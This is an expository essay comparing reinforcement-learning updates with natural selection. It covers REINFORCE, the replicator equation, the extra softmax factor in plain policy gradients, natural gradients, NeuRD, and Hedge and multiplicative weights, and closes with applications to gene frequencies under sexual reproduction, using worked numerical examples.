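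In both processes, the covariance is zero if every type earns the same reward or if only one type is present. A feature can also spread in either process because it accompanies success, even if it doesn't contribute to it.

REINFORCE's covariance has a causal meaning that Price's can lack, because it equals the slope of V. Suppose that in the length example, DNA length has no effect on reward and Y earns more for another reason. Raising θ still increases expected reward at a rate of 3.6, because the learner then takes Y more often. The covariance correctly gives the effect of changing θ, but not the effect of lengthening the DNA, which would be zero.

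Williams observed that REINFORCE works by correlating variations in each unit's output with variations in reward, ignoring how the units connect. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, uses the known connections to trace how each part affects the next. Williams showed how to combine them, using REINFORCE at the random outputs and backpropagation through the deterministic parts. Language model training has this form, since the choice of tokens is random and backpropagation computes how each weight affects their probabilities.

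Frank writes that natural selection implicitly back-propagates reproductive success to the genes. This reasonably describes the result, because genes that contribute to success tend to spread. But no natural process works backwards through an animal's development to calculate what each gene contributed. Selection depends on which genes the successful animals happened to have, and in this respect it resembles REINFORCE more than backpropagation.

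### The covariance-based law of effect

Psychologists have compared learning with natural selection for much longer. In 1981 B. F. Skinner argued that reinforcement and natural selection are two instances of one causal principle, selection by consequences. His approach is circular if a reinforcer is defined as whatever strengthens the behaviour it follows, because reinforcers then strengthen behaviour by definition. In *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, Borgstede avoids this circularity by defining the value of spending an extra unit of time on an activity as the expected effect of that time on the animal's *evolutionary fitness*, its genetic contribution to the future population.

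Borgstede and Eggert (2021), in *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, then applied Price's equation twice. At the level of the population, its second term covers changes within individuals. They split that term again, treating repeated occasions in one animal's life as the population. Their *covariance-based law of effect* gives the change in the animal's average behaviour:

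Δb = β Cov(b, p) + δ

Here b is the amount of some behaviour on each occasion, such as time spent at a feeder. p is a *fitness predictor*, an event such as finding food that tends to go with survival and reproduction. The slope β measures how strongly p predicts fitness, and δ is the change from all other sources. Food acts as the reward because it predicts fitness. In REINFORCE, an engineer chooses both the reward and the learning rate, and neither has to be related to survival.

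Borgstede and Eggert use the law to explain several established findings, including matching and blocking. In matching, animals divide their behaviour between options roughly in proportion to the rewards each provides. In blocking, an animal learns little about a new signal if an earlier one already predicts the food. Borgstede and Luque (2021), in *The Covariance Based Law of Effect*, extend the account of matching to experiments that impose a delay whenever the animal switches between options.

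These explanations need assumptions beyond the law. *Model-Based Estimates for Operant Selection* (Borgstede and Anselme, 2024) acknowledges that the law is a mathematical identity and makes no testable predictions on its own. The paper compares it to Newton's F = ma, which predicts nothing until someone specifies the forces. REINFORCE, by contrast, fully determines the next set of parameters from the rewards and the actions taken, with no remainder like δ.

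Borgstede and Anselme were also the first to apply the approach to experimental data. Nine pigeons searched a board with 60 covered holes, half of which held one piece of food each. Between the first and fourth days of training, their average rate of finding food doubled from 0.03 to 0.06 items per unit of time. That rate is the product of three quantities: the share of time spent on the side with food, the speed of pecking there, and the number of items found per peck. For each quantity, they calculated the value that would have given the pigeon its day-one rate of finding food if the other two quantities had their day-four values. They counted the difference between this value and the one observed on day four as selection.

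By this measure, selection increased the share of time on the food side by 0.38 on average, although the actual share fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The estimate equals the share on day four multiplied by one minus the ratio of the old food rate to the new one, so it is positive whenever a pigeon finds food faster. One pigeon cut its share of time on the food side from 0.89 to 0.48, yet its estimate was still 0.12. The estimates for pecking speed and accuracy have the same form, so all three had to be positive for all nine pigeons. Borgstede and Anselme warn against adding the estimates together, because each assumes that selection acted on one behaviour alone. The data show that the pigeons got better at finding food, but the positive estimates are not separate evidence that selection acted on each behaviour.

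## The replicator equation and the extra factor in softmax policy gradients

In the running example, selection divides the numbers −0.39, 0.405 and −0.015 by the average reward and adds the results to the probabilities, while REINFORCE adds the numbers to the logits. This difference remains when the steps are very small, but it is easier to describe because each process then follows a differential equation, and the policy gradient's equation has one more factor of π.

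### Selection in continuous time

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, modelled a population whose members play a game against each other, such as a contest over food. Each animal uses one strategy all its life, its offspring use the same strategy, and users of successful strategies reproduce faster. Let nᵢ be the number of animals using strategy i and fᵢ their growth rate, so that nᵢ increases at the rate fᵢnᵢ. The whole population N then increases at the rate f̄N, where f̄ is the average growth rate. Differentiating the share πᵢ = nᵢ/N gives the *replicator equation*:

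dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Fitness here is a growth rate, not the factor by which a type multiplies in one round. It can be negative, and adding 10 to every type's fitness leaves the bracket unchanged, because average fitness also rises by 10. Rewards can therefore be used directly as fitness, and the bracket becomes the advantage. In the running example, the rates of change are again −0.39 for X, 0.405 for Y and −0.015 for Z.

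Dividing the equation by πᵢ shows that the logarithm of a type's share grows at a rate equal to its advantage. The share therefore grows if the type's reward is above average and shrinks if it is below, however rare or common the type is. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) uses this logarithmic form throughout.

If the rewards stay fixed, each type's share at time t is proportional to its starting share times exp(Rᵢt). At t = 1, X, Y and Z have shares of 0.201, 0.743 and 0.055. Z's share keeps falling because its reward is below average at the start and the average only rises. The average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards (initially 0.8025), which is Fisher's theorem in continuous time.

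In a game, fitness also depends on what the other players do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a contest between aggressive "hawks" and peaceful "doves". A hawk gets 2 against a dove but −1 against another hawk, while a dove gets 0 against a hawk and 1 against another dove. If 20% of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 1.4 and a dove 0.8, so hawks spread. If 80% are hawks, the averages are −0.4 and 0.2, so hawks decline. The population settles at half hawks and half doves.

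Taylor and Jonker mention that such changes could happen because successful animals have more offspring, or because individuals switch to strategies that are doing well. The second mechanism needs no births or deaths, and neither does a change in a single learner's habits.

### A learner that follows the equation

In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a simple rule for such a learner. After taking an action and receiving a reward R, the learner shifts all its probabilities a fraction αR of the way towards always taking that action:

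- the action taken: π rises by αR(1 − π)
- every other action: π falls by αRπ

With two actions, this is the special case of REINFORCE that Williams obtained with a learning rate of αp(1 − p).

The average step follows from adding up the cases. Action a gains probability when the learner takes it, which happens with probability π(a), and loses some whenever the learner takes another action b:

E[Δπ(a)] = π(a) · αR(a)(1 − π(a)) − Σ π(b) · αR(b)π(a), summed over b ≠ a

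Multiplying out the first part gives απ(a)R(a) minus απ(a) · π(a)R(a). That last piece is the one missing from the sum over the other actions. With it, the sum runs over all actions and equals απ(a)V, so

E[Δπ(a)] = απ(a)[R(a) − V]

This is the replicator equation multiplied by α. The average reward V appears in the equation, even though the rule doesn't use it, because every action loses probability whenever another action earns a reward.

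Cross's model assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but it also works for the running example if αR stays below 1. With α = 0.1, taking Y changes the three probabilities by −0.18, 0.21 and −0.03. Taking X, the worst action, still raises the probability of X by 0.04. The expected changes over all three actions are −0.039, 0.0405 and −0.0015.

The average step is exact for any α, but one learner's path is random. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the path approaches a solution of the replicator equation as the steps shrink, and called this a "non-biological interpretation" of evolutionary game theory. In stating the theorem, Garrido-Merchán adds that the convergence holds over any fixed, finite time.

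That restriction matters because a Cross learner can get stuck. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that the learner's policy stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1. In the running example with α = 0.1, there is about a 1% chance that the learner takes X on every trial, becoming ever more likely to choose its worst option. With α = 0.01, the chance is practically zero. This cannot happen under the replicator equation, because Y's share always grows.

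*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes several reinforcement schemes besides Cross's rule that also lead to the replicator equation. *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules* (2004) identifies a large variety of rules that guarantee certain kinds of improvement from one period to the next. All of these rules are related to the replicator dynamics.

### Where the second factor comes from

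Plain policy gradient is not one of these rules. It moves each action's logit at a rate of π(a)A(a), where A(a) is the action's advantage, and softmax then turns the logit changes into probability changes. An action gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average logit, weighted by probability:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [change in a's logit − Σ π(b) × change in b's logit]

Putting π(a)A(a) in place of the logit changes gives

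dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [π(a)A(a) − Σ π(b)²A(b)]

The first π(a) inside the bracket is the extra factor, and it appears because softmax enters the calculation twice. A rare action's logit has little effect on expected reward, so a gradient step changes that logit only slightly. This small change then has little effect on the action's probability, again because the action is rare.

In the running example, the sum Σ π(b)²A(b) is −0.234 + 0.1215 − 0.0015 = −0.114. The rates of change are then:

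| Type | Advantage | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.65 | −0.39 | −0.1656 |
| Y | 1.35 | 0.405 | 0.1557 |
| Z | −0.15 | −0.015 | 0.0099 |

Z gains probability although its reward is below average, which the replicator equation never allows. It gains because its logit falls at a rate of only 0.015, while X's logit falls at 0.39 and the weighted average falls at 0.114.

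The effect is small and temporary in this example. If we follow the gradient further, Z rises from 0.100 to about 0.103, then drops back below 0.100 around when Y reaches one half. Under the replicator equation, Z has fallen to 0.086 when Y reaches one half. The effect occurs only with at least three types. With two, the better one always gains under both equations, though at different speeds.

A below-average action can also gain probability for a reason unrelated to the extra factor of π. Q-learning estimates each action's value and, in one common version, chooses actions by a softmax of these estimates at a fixed temperature. Garrido-Merchán gives the limit of a variant that updates all the estimates together. This limit is the replicator equation divided by the temperature, plus a term that pulls the policy towards equal probabilities, as mutation would. At a temperature of 1 in the running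 example, this term adds 0.14 to Z's rate of change, while selection subtracts only 0.015. A rise in a poor action's probability is therefore not enough to identify the extra factor of π.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) treats the result of a small replicator step from the current policy as a target. It proves that one gradient step on the parameters to reduce the KL divergence from the target to the policy is exactly a plain policy gradient step. This seems at first to contradict the difference between the two equations.

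There is no contradiction, because the extra factor comes from stopping after one gradient step towards the replicator target. A replicator step of size 0.1 sets a target of 0.561, 0.3405 and 0.0985. One gradient step of size 1 towards it takes the policy only to about 0.583, 0.316 and 0.101, so Z's probability rises even though its target is below its starting value. Repeating the gradient step many times with the same target would bring the policy to the target.

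### The natural gradient and its measure of distance

Gradient ascent looks for the small change that raises V the most, among all changes of the same size. The answer depends on how one measures size. Plain policy gradient uses ordinary distance between lists of parameters, here the logits. The natural gradient uses the *Fisher–Rao metric*, which gives a small change Δπ in the probabilities the squared length

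Σ (Δπᵢ)² / πᵢ

Dividing by πᵢ makes a change count for more if the type is rare. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 contributes fifty times as much to the squared length as raising one from 0.50 to 0.51. The first change also takes a smaller sample to detect, because it doubles how often the event occurs. For small changes, half the squared length is close to the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. In the running example, half the squared length for the single round of selection is 0.147, and the KL divergences in the two directions are 0.135 and 0.131.

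The gain in V is Σ RᵢΔπᵢ. Among changes of a fixed size by this measure, the gain is largest when Δπᵢ/πᵢ is proportional to Rᵢ minus a constant. The changes must add up to zero, so the constant is V and the best direction is πᵢ(Rᵢ − V), as in the replicator equation. Shahshahani introduced the same metric into the mathematics of selection in 1979, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* notes that biologists' "Shahshahani metric" and statisticians' Fisher–Rao metric are the same.

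The *Fisher information matrix* F of a softmax policy has π(a)(1 − π(a)) on its diagonal and −π(a)π(b) everywhere else. Multiplying the list of rewards by F gives the gradient for the logits, and multiplying small logit changes by F gives the resulting probability changes. Plain policy gradient therefore multiplies the rewards by F twice. The natural gradient undoes one of these multiplications, which cancels the extra factor and leaves logit changes equal to the rewards, 1, 3 and 1.5. Softmax then multiplies these changes by F, so the probabilities change at rates of −0.39, 0.405 and −0.015.

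At this policy, neither direction is much better. Per unit of Fisher–Rao length, the natural gradient raises V by 0.896 and the plain gradient by 0.886. Per unit of distance between logits, the plain gradient raises V by 0.562 and the natural gradient by 0.545.

A stronger reason to prefer the Fisher–Rao metric is that it ignores arbitrary choices about what counts as a separate type. Suppose action X comes in two versions that differ only in name, each with probability 0.3, reward 1 and its own logit. Under the replicator equation, the combined rate for X is still −0.39, and Z's is still −0.015. Under the plain gradient, the combined rate for X shrinks from −0.1656 to −0.1188, and Z's rate changes from +0.0099 to −0.0018, so Z's probability now falls instead of rising. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çayci and Montúfar, 2024)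 cites a theorem by Čencov that, up to scaling, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only one that stays the same when outcomes are split or merged in ways that carry no information, as in this example.

Müller and colleagues also describe the whole path of the natural gradient in terms of the KL divergence. At time t, the policy is the one that maximises

V − (1/t) × KL divergence from the starting policy

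Running the replicator equation for longer therefore has the same effect as weakening a KL penalty. The policy of 0.201, 0.743 and 0.055 at t = 1 is also the best policy under a penalty of one unit of reward per unit of KL divergence from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best policy does not depend on the method used to find it, so following the plain gradient until the penalised problem is fully solved also leads to a point on the replicator path, though by a different route.

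The exact natural gradient takes a lot of computation in a large network, because the Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. Müller and colleagues count PPO among the practical versions of the method. But PPO limits how far probabilities move, and its gradients still pass through the softmax, so it doesn't cancel the extra factor exactly.

### Slow learning near certainty

The extra factor matters most when a learner is nearly certain and circumstances change. Suppose a learner has two actions, X and Y, and almost always takes X. Then Y becomes better, with a reward 1 higher than X's. Under the replicator equation, Y's probability p grows at the rate p(1 − p). Under the plain gradient it grows at 2p²(1 − p)². At p = 0.01, the second rate is about fifty times smaller. The table gives the time Y needs to reach a probability of one half, with a learning rate of 1:

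| Y's starting probability | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 5,009 |

Each tenfold drop in the starting probability adds 2.3 to the replicator's time but multiplies the plain gradient's time by about ten. A larger learning rate would divide both columns by the same number, so it can't change this pattern.

Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The "even" player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner saw the rewards of all its actions after every round, so neither sampling noise nor a neural network could have caused slow learning.

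They measured *regret*, the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best single action in hindsight. Over 100 rounds, always playing tails earns −40 + 60 = 20. The plain gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with the step size tuned separately for each length of game. When they added a third action that forfeits the round, with a reward of −1 every time, the regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

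The comparison algorithm was Hedge, a discrete-time relative of the replicator equation that adds each action's reward, times a step size, to its logit. Its regret stayed nearly constant, with or without the useless action. Even so, Hedge took time to switch. If heads is better for the first 40 of 100 rounds and tails is better for the rest, heads stays ahead in total reward until round 80, so Hedge plays mostly heads until about then. It earns roughly 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, the same as always playing tails. A learner that never switched would earn −20.

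The useless action, forfeiting, does harm by gaining probability in the same way Z did. Suppose that at the switch the learner plays heads with probability 0.98 and the other two actions with 0.01 each. The average reward is then −0.98, so the advantages are −0.02 for heads, 1.98 for tails and −0.02 for forfeiting. Hedge moves the logits in proportion to these numbers, and tails gains on heads at a rate of 2. The plain gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, which gives −0.0196, 0.0198 and −0.0002. The tails logit rises slowly despite its large advantage because tails is rare. Heads is common, but its advantage is close to zero because its own bad reward dominates the average. The forfeit logit hardly moves while the heads logit falls, so forfeiting gains probability almost half as fast as tails does.

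### Neural Replicator Dynamics

The remedy proposed by Hennes and colleagues, *Neural Replicator Dynamics* or NeuRD, changes one line of the algorithm. Both versions add up the advantages of all actions, each multiplied by a gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ:

- plain policy gradient: Σ A(a) × gradient of π(a)
- NeuRD: Σ A(a) × gradient of a's logit

NeuRD skips the softmax when it computes the gradient. When each action has its own logit, it is identical to Hedge. In a network, it in effect uses the natural gradient for the softmax layer and the ordinary gradient for the layers below, so it avoids the huge Fisher matrix that a natural gradient over the whole network would need.

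Their tests used small games. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, they averaged each method's policy over time and measured how much the players could still gain by switching to their best replies. This potential gain kept shrinking for NeuRD but levelled off for the plain gradient. They also trained networks with two layers of 128 units on two simplified forms of poker and on the bidding game Goofspiel, reversing the sign of all rewards every 330,000 updates. NeuRD converged faster in all three games and finished closer to equilibrium. They compared NeuRD only with the plain gradient, so the results support removing the factor but don't show that NeuRD is the best way to do it.

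The change also has drawbacks. The logits can grow without limit, so Hennes and colleagues stop updating them once they leave a set range. NeuRD also needs an estimate of every action's advantage, including actions the learner didn't take. In their experiments, a second network provided these estimates. A learner that knows only the reward of the action it took would have to divide by that action's probability to get the same average update. In the matching-pennies example, the learner plays tails on one trial in a hundred, and the logit would change by 198 on that trial, compared with about 2 under REINFORCE. The extra factor of π slows learning about rare actions, but it also prevents such jumps.

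### Equally good types

The two equations also give different results for types that earn the same reward. Suppose Z's reward rises to 3, so that Y and Z are equally good and X is worse. Under the replicator equation, the logarithms of Y's and Z's shares grow at the same rate, so the ratio of Y to Z stays at three to one. X dies out, and the policy ends at 0.75 for Y and 0.25 for Z. Müller and colleagues describe the general result that, of all the best policies, the natural gradient reaches the one closest to its starting point in KL divergence.

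The plain gradient favours whichever good type is more common. Y and Z have the same advantage, but Y's logit rises three times as fast because Y has three times the probability. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that the ratio between two equally good types keeps growing if they start out unequal. The proof relies on the fact that the difference between the reciprocals of their softmax weights stays constant. Y and Z start with weights of 3 and 1, so their reciprocals are 1/3 and 1, and the difference is always 2/3. Both reciprocals shrink as the weights grow, but Z's can never fall below 2/3. Z's weight therefore never exceeds 1.5, while Y's can grow without limit.

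The paper leaves open whether the more common type takes over completely. It does when each type has a separate logit. The logit changes π(a)A(a) always add up to zero, so the sum of the logits stays fixed. X's logit falls without limit as X dies out, so another logit must rise without limit. Z's weight stays below 1.5, so the rising logit must be Y's, and Y's share approaches 1. Y takes over gradually. When X has fallen to 1%, Y outnumbers Z by about 24 to one.

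In the paper, the types are whole ways of behaving that a language model has learned to mix. Two of them may earn the same reward on the training tasks but act differently elsewhere. Their starting shares then influence what the model does outside training, and under the plain gradient a small initial lead can decide which one dominates.

All of this assumes exact gradients. A Cross learner follows the replicator equation on average, but each learner's path is random. Once only Y and Z remain, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, those probabilities don't change on average, but each trial shifts them slightly until one action is gone. About three quarters of such learners end up always taking Y and the rest always taking Z, so the three-to-one ratio persists only across the group.

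## Multiplicative weights in algorithms and in sexual populations

Hedge, which handled the switch in matching pennies far better than the plain gradient did, belongs to a family of algorithms called *multiplicative weights*. These algorithms suit a learner that chooses among the same options every round and then finds out how well each one did. The learner keeps a weight for every option, multiplies it by a factor that increases with the option's payoff, and divides by the total to get probabilities. Papadimitriou (2014) lists versions going back to 1958 and notes that people have discovered the method "again and again". A growing population of bacteria goes through the same two steps, since its types multiply by different factors and their shares still add up to one.

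### Linear and exponential weights

The two common versions differ only in the factor:

- linear: new weight = old weight × (1 + ε × payoff)
- exponential, or Hedge: new weight = old weight × exp(η × payoff)

Here ε and η are learning rates. With the rewards of the running example and a rate of 0.1, the linear factors for X, Y and Z are 1.1, 1.3 and 1.15, and the new probabilities are 0.567, 0.335 and 0.099. Hedge at the same rate gives 0.560, 0.342 and 0.098.

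In the linear version, a type's probability changes by

Δπ = επ(R − V) / (1 + εV)

As ε shrinks, the denominator approaches 1, leaving ε times the rate in the replicator equation. Hedge has the same limit, because exp(ηR) is close to 1 + ηR when ηR is small. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (Avramopoulos, 2014) uses this approximation to obtain a discrete-time replicator equation from Hedge. The table shows Y's gain in one step divided by the learning rate, for which the replicator equation gives 0.405.

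| Learning rate | Linear | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.443 |
| 0.1 | 0.348 | 0.420 |
| 0.01 | 0.398 | 0.407 |

If ε is very large, the 1 in 1 + εR hardly matters, and each weight grows in proportion to its payoff. Meir and Parkes (2015) call this the parameter-free version in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, and we can call it *proportional selection*. It is the same as one round of selection with rewards as fitnesses, which gave 0.364, 0.545 and 0.091.

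Using a smaller ε is equivalent to adding a larger constant to every reward before proportional selection. The factor 1 + εR equals ε(1/ε + R), and the ε in front cancels when we divide by the total. Linear weights with a rate of 0.1 are therefore the same as proportional selection after adding 10 to every reward.

### Reward as the logarithm of fitness

With a learning rate of 1, Hedge multiplies the weights of X, Y and Z by 2.72, 20.1 and 4.48. The new probabilities are 0.201, 0.743 and 0.055, exactly the replicator equation's solution at t = 1. When rewards are fixed, Hedge's probabilities lie on the replicator equation's trajectory for any learning rate.

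Hedge is also proportional selection in which a type's fitness is exp(ηR). Reward therefore corresponds to the logarithm of fitness, and this changes what happens when someone shifts or rescales the rewards:

| Rewards of X, Y, Z | Proportional selection | Hedge at rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 1.5 | 0.364, 0.545, 0.091 | 0.201, 0.743, 0.055 |
| 11, 13, 11.5 (10 added) | 0.567, 0.335, 0.099 | 0.201, 0.743, 0.055 |
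| 10, 30, 15 (multiplied by 10) | 0.364, 0.545, 0.091 | 0.000, 1.000, 0.000 |
| −1, 1, −0.5 (2 subtracted) | meaningless | 0.201, 0.743, 0.055 |

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the update in Hedge, because it multiplies every fitness by the same number, which then cancels. The policy gradient doesn't change either. But proportional selection nearly stops, because 13 offspring are only slightly more than 11. Rewards, unlike offspring counts, can be negative. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes two of the fitnesses in proportional selection negative, and the formula then gives Y a probability of −0.86.

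The logarithm appears because fitnesses multiply from one round to the next, while rewards add up. A type with fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5 in alternate rounds has an average fitness of 1 but shrinks by a quarter every two rounds, as its negative average log fitness predicts. In lecture notes on population genetics, Barton (2016) plots the ratio of two competing alleles (variants of one gene) on a logarithmic scale and gets a straight line whose slope is the difference in log fitness. If this slope is 0.01 and the better allele starts at one in 100,000, it takes about 1,150 generations to become common.

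### Natural gradient steps of finite size

In continuous time, the natural gradient of a softmax policy follows the replicator equation. In actual training, each natural gradient step is finite and adds ηR to an action's logit, where η is the step size and R is the action's reward. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the step multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηR) and normalises, which is exactly the Hedge update even when the step is large.

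The result extends to tasks with many decisions if the policy is *tabular*, meaning that it has a separate logit for every action in every state. A state is a situation the learner can be in, such as a position in a game or the text written so far. The payoff of an action is now its *action value* Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. As Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, write the update,

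new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(η Q(s, a))

The learner runs a separate copy of Hedge in each state. The ordinary gradient is larger in states that the learner visits often, but the Fisher matrix contains the same visiting frequencies, so the frequencies cancel in the natural gradient. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) uses advantages in place of action values. The probabilities are the same either way, because the two quantities differ by the same amount for every action in a given state.

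Payoffs now change as the policy changes. Suppose a learner first chooses between stopping, for a reward of 2, and continuing to the choice among X, Y and Z. Continuing is worth 1.65 under the current policy, so an update at rate 1 lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.41. But the same update also improves the policy for the second choice, which raises the value of continuing to 2.51. The next update therefore raises the probability of continuing to 0.54.

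Lee and Ryu study the setting that developers use for language models, where a reward at the end counts in full however long the response is. They prove that, with exact action values and a constant learning rate, the gap to the best achievable expected reward after k updates is at most a constant divided by k. The proof assumes a full table of logits, which no language model has.

### The regret guarantee

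Multiplicative weights became popular because of a guarantee about regret, the shortfall against the best single option in hindsight. Suppose there are n options with equal starting weights, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and ε is at most one half. After T rounds, the regret of the linear version is at most

εT + ln(n) / ε

The best choice of ε is √(ln(n) / T), which makes the bound 2√(T ln n). With ten options and 1,000 rounds, the learner's expected payoff per round is at most 0.096 below the best option's. With 100,000 rounds, it is at most 0.0096 below.

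The proof compares the total weight with the weight of one option. Each of the n options starts with a weight of 1, so the total starts at n. Each round multiplies the total by 1 plus ε times the learner's expected payoff in that round, so it ends at no more than n exp(εG), where G is the learner's expected total payoff. An option with total payoff Gᵢ ends with a weight of at least exp(εGᵢ − ε²T). The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so n exp(εG) is at least exp(εGᵢ − ε²T). Taking logarithms and dividing by ε gives the bound.

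The proof holds whether the payoffs are random or chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm. But the learner has to see the payoff of every option after every round, including the ones it didn't choose, whereas a language model in training gets rewards only for the responses it generated. The guarantee also covers only the options available from the start. It compares the learner with a fixed option, not with someone who switches at the right moments, so Hedge could have almost no regret in matching pennies and still earn only 20 over 100 rounds.

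### What low regret leaves open in games

When several learners adapt to one another, their choices may keep changing even if each learner has low regret. Meir and Parkes note that in games generally, multiplicative weights need not converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

In an example from Avramopoulos with two parallel roads, the delay on the first equals its share of the traffic, and the delay on the second is ten times its share. The delays are equal when ten elevenths of the traffic, or 90.9%, takes the first road. Under Hedge at rate 1, the first road's share goes from 95% to 92.4%, then 91.2%, and settles at 90.9%. At rate 5, it goes from 95% to 67% and then to almost 100%. Avramopoulos shows that this rule has a cycle of length three, which implies chaotic behaviour by a theorem of Li and Yorke.

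Stronger results hold for *potential games*, in which one common function measures how much any player gains by changing strategy. The simplest are games with a shared payoff. Fox and colleagues prove that in a many-state version of potential games, learners who each run the natural policy gradient separately converge to an equilibrium if the steps are small. Proportional selection does not require small steps. Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2021), in *Making the most of potential*, prove that each round raises the common payoff until the players reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

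### Genes as players

*Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) applied this theory to sexual reproduction. When bacteria reproduce by copying their whole genome, selection among genotypes is a single run of the algorithm. In sexual reproduction, offspring inherit some genes from each parent, so an allele that does well in combination with one allele may soon be combined with a different one.

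Chastain and colleagues treat each gene as a player in a game:

| Game | Population |
|---|---|
| player | gene |
| strategy | allele |
| probability of a strategy | frequency of the allele |
| payoff, the same for all players | fitness of the organism |
| learning rate ε | strength of selection s |

The following numbers come from Meir and Parkes. The organisms are *haploid*, meaning they carry one copy of each gene. Gene A has three alleles and gene B has two, and at first the alleles combine at random.

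| | b₁ (40%) | b₂ (60%) | Average fitness of carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (25%) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| a₂ (25%) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| a₃ (50%) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.00 |

The population's average fitness is 1.005. After one generation, a₂'s frequency is 25% × 1.32 / 1.005 = 32.8%, while a₁ falls to 17.4% and a₃ to 49.8%. The same rule applies to gene B, where b₁ rises from 40% to 50.7%. Each gene has undergone one round of proportional selection, in which an allele's payoff is the average fitness of its carriers.

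Chastain and colleagues assume *weak selection*, meaning that every fitness can be written as 1 + sΔ, where s is small and Δ lies between −1 and 1. Averaging over partners then gives each allele a factor of 1 + sΔ̄, where Δ̄ is its average Δ. This is the linear version of multiplicative weights with ε = s. An earlier version of the work, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), calls an allele's average fitness across partners its *mixability*. It argues that selection favors the largest entry in the fitness table under asexual reproduction, but the rows and columns with the highest averages under sexual reproduction. On this view, the central feature of sex is that it breaks up lucky combinations, which is usually counted as a disadvantage.

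### What the genes are said to maximise

The 2014 paper also describes each gene as maximising the cumulative expected fitness of its alleles plus the *entropy* of their frequencies. Entropy, a measure of diversity, is zero when only one allele remains and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n alleles are equally common.

When Hedge starts with equal weights, this is another form of the KL-penalised problem from the natural gradient, because the KL divergence from equal frequencies is ln n minus the entropy. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014), Papadimitriou says that evolution is "hedging its bets" by keeping a lot of diversity.

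The formula gives little support to that reading. Cumulative fitness differences keep growing, but entropy can't exceed ln n. If one of two alleles has an advantage of 1% per generation, the cumulative difference after 1,000 generations is about 10, while the maximum entropy is 0.69. By then the worse allele has fallen to about 0.005% of the population. The entropy term reflects how slowly selection removes an allele, but it doesn't keep the allele from disappearing.

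The 2012 version gave a separate argument for diversity, proving that random fitness tables can be expected to have many equilibria in which a good share of the alleles survive. These equilibria explain diversity only if a population reaches one and stays there. Barton's notes state that haploid populations with constant fitnesses always end up with one allele per gene. In organisms with two copies of each gene, selection can preserve several alleles if individuals carrying two different alleles are the fittest.

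Barton, Sebastian Novak and Tiago Paixão wrote a commentary on the paper. According to IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014), they accepted the equivalence and pointed out that selection already has several equivalent mathematical descriptions, much as mechanics can start from Newton's laws or the principle of least action. They saw the analogy as a first step towards exchanging ideas between the two fields. Barton had been more reserved in Quanta Magazine a few weeks earlier. He called the account of diversity a "speculative suggestion" and said the theorems were tools for building intuition that nobody can really test in living organisms. The computational biologist Chris Adami thought the point about entropy was deep, but said the link remains "just an observation" unless it leads to something new in either field.

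The biologist Stephen Stearns found one consequence "wildly implausible", namely that every past generation contributes equally to the next. For allele frequencies, this follows from multiplication. An allele that doubled its share relative to a competitor a thousand generations ago has the same lead today as one that did so in the last generation, if nothing else has changed the ratio since. This doesn't mean that a distant ancestor affects an individual's fitness as much as a grandparent does.

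### The correction by Meir and Parkes

Meir and Parkes show that the result is more general than Chastain and colleagues thought in one respect and weaker in two others. It doesn't require weak selection. Fitnesses in their table run from 0.5 to 1.5, and the allele frequencies still follow the algorithm exactly. If selection comes before recombination, then for any fitness table and any starting population,

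new frequency of an allele = old frequency × average fitness of its carriers / average fitness of the population

Recombination does not appear in the formula because it moves alleles between organisms without changing the number of copies of each allele. The change in an allele's frequency is also the selection term of the Price equation, with a trait equal to 1 for carriers of the allele and 0 for other organisms. If recombination comes before selection, a similar formula holds, but the payoff combines the allele's average fitness with its actual partners and its average fitness with randomly drawn partners.

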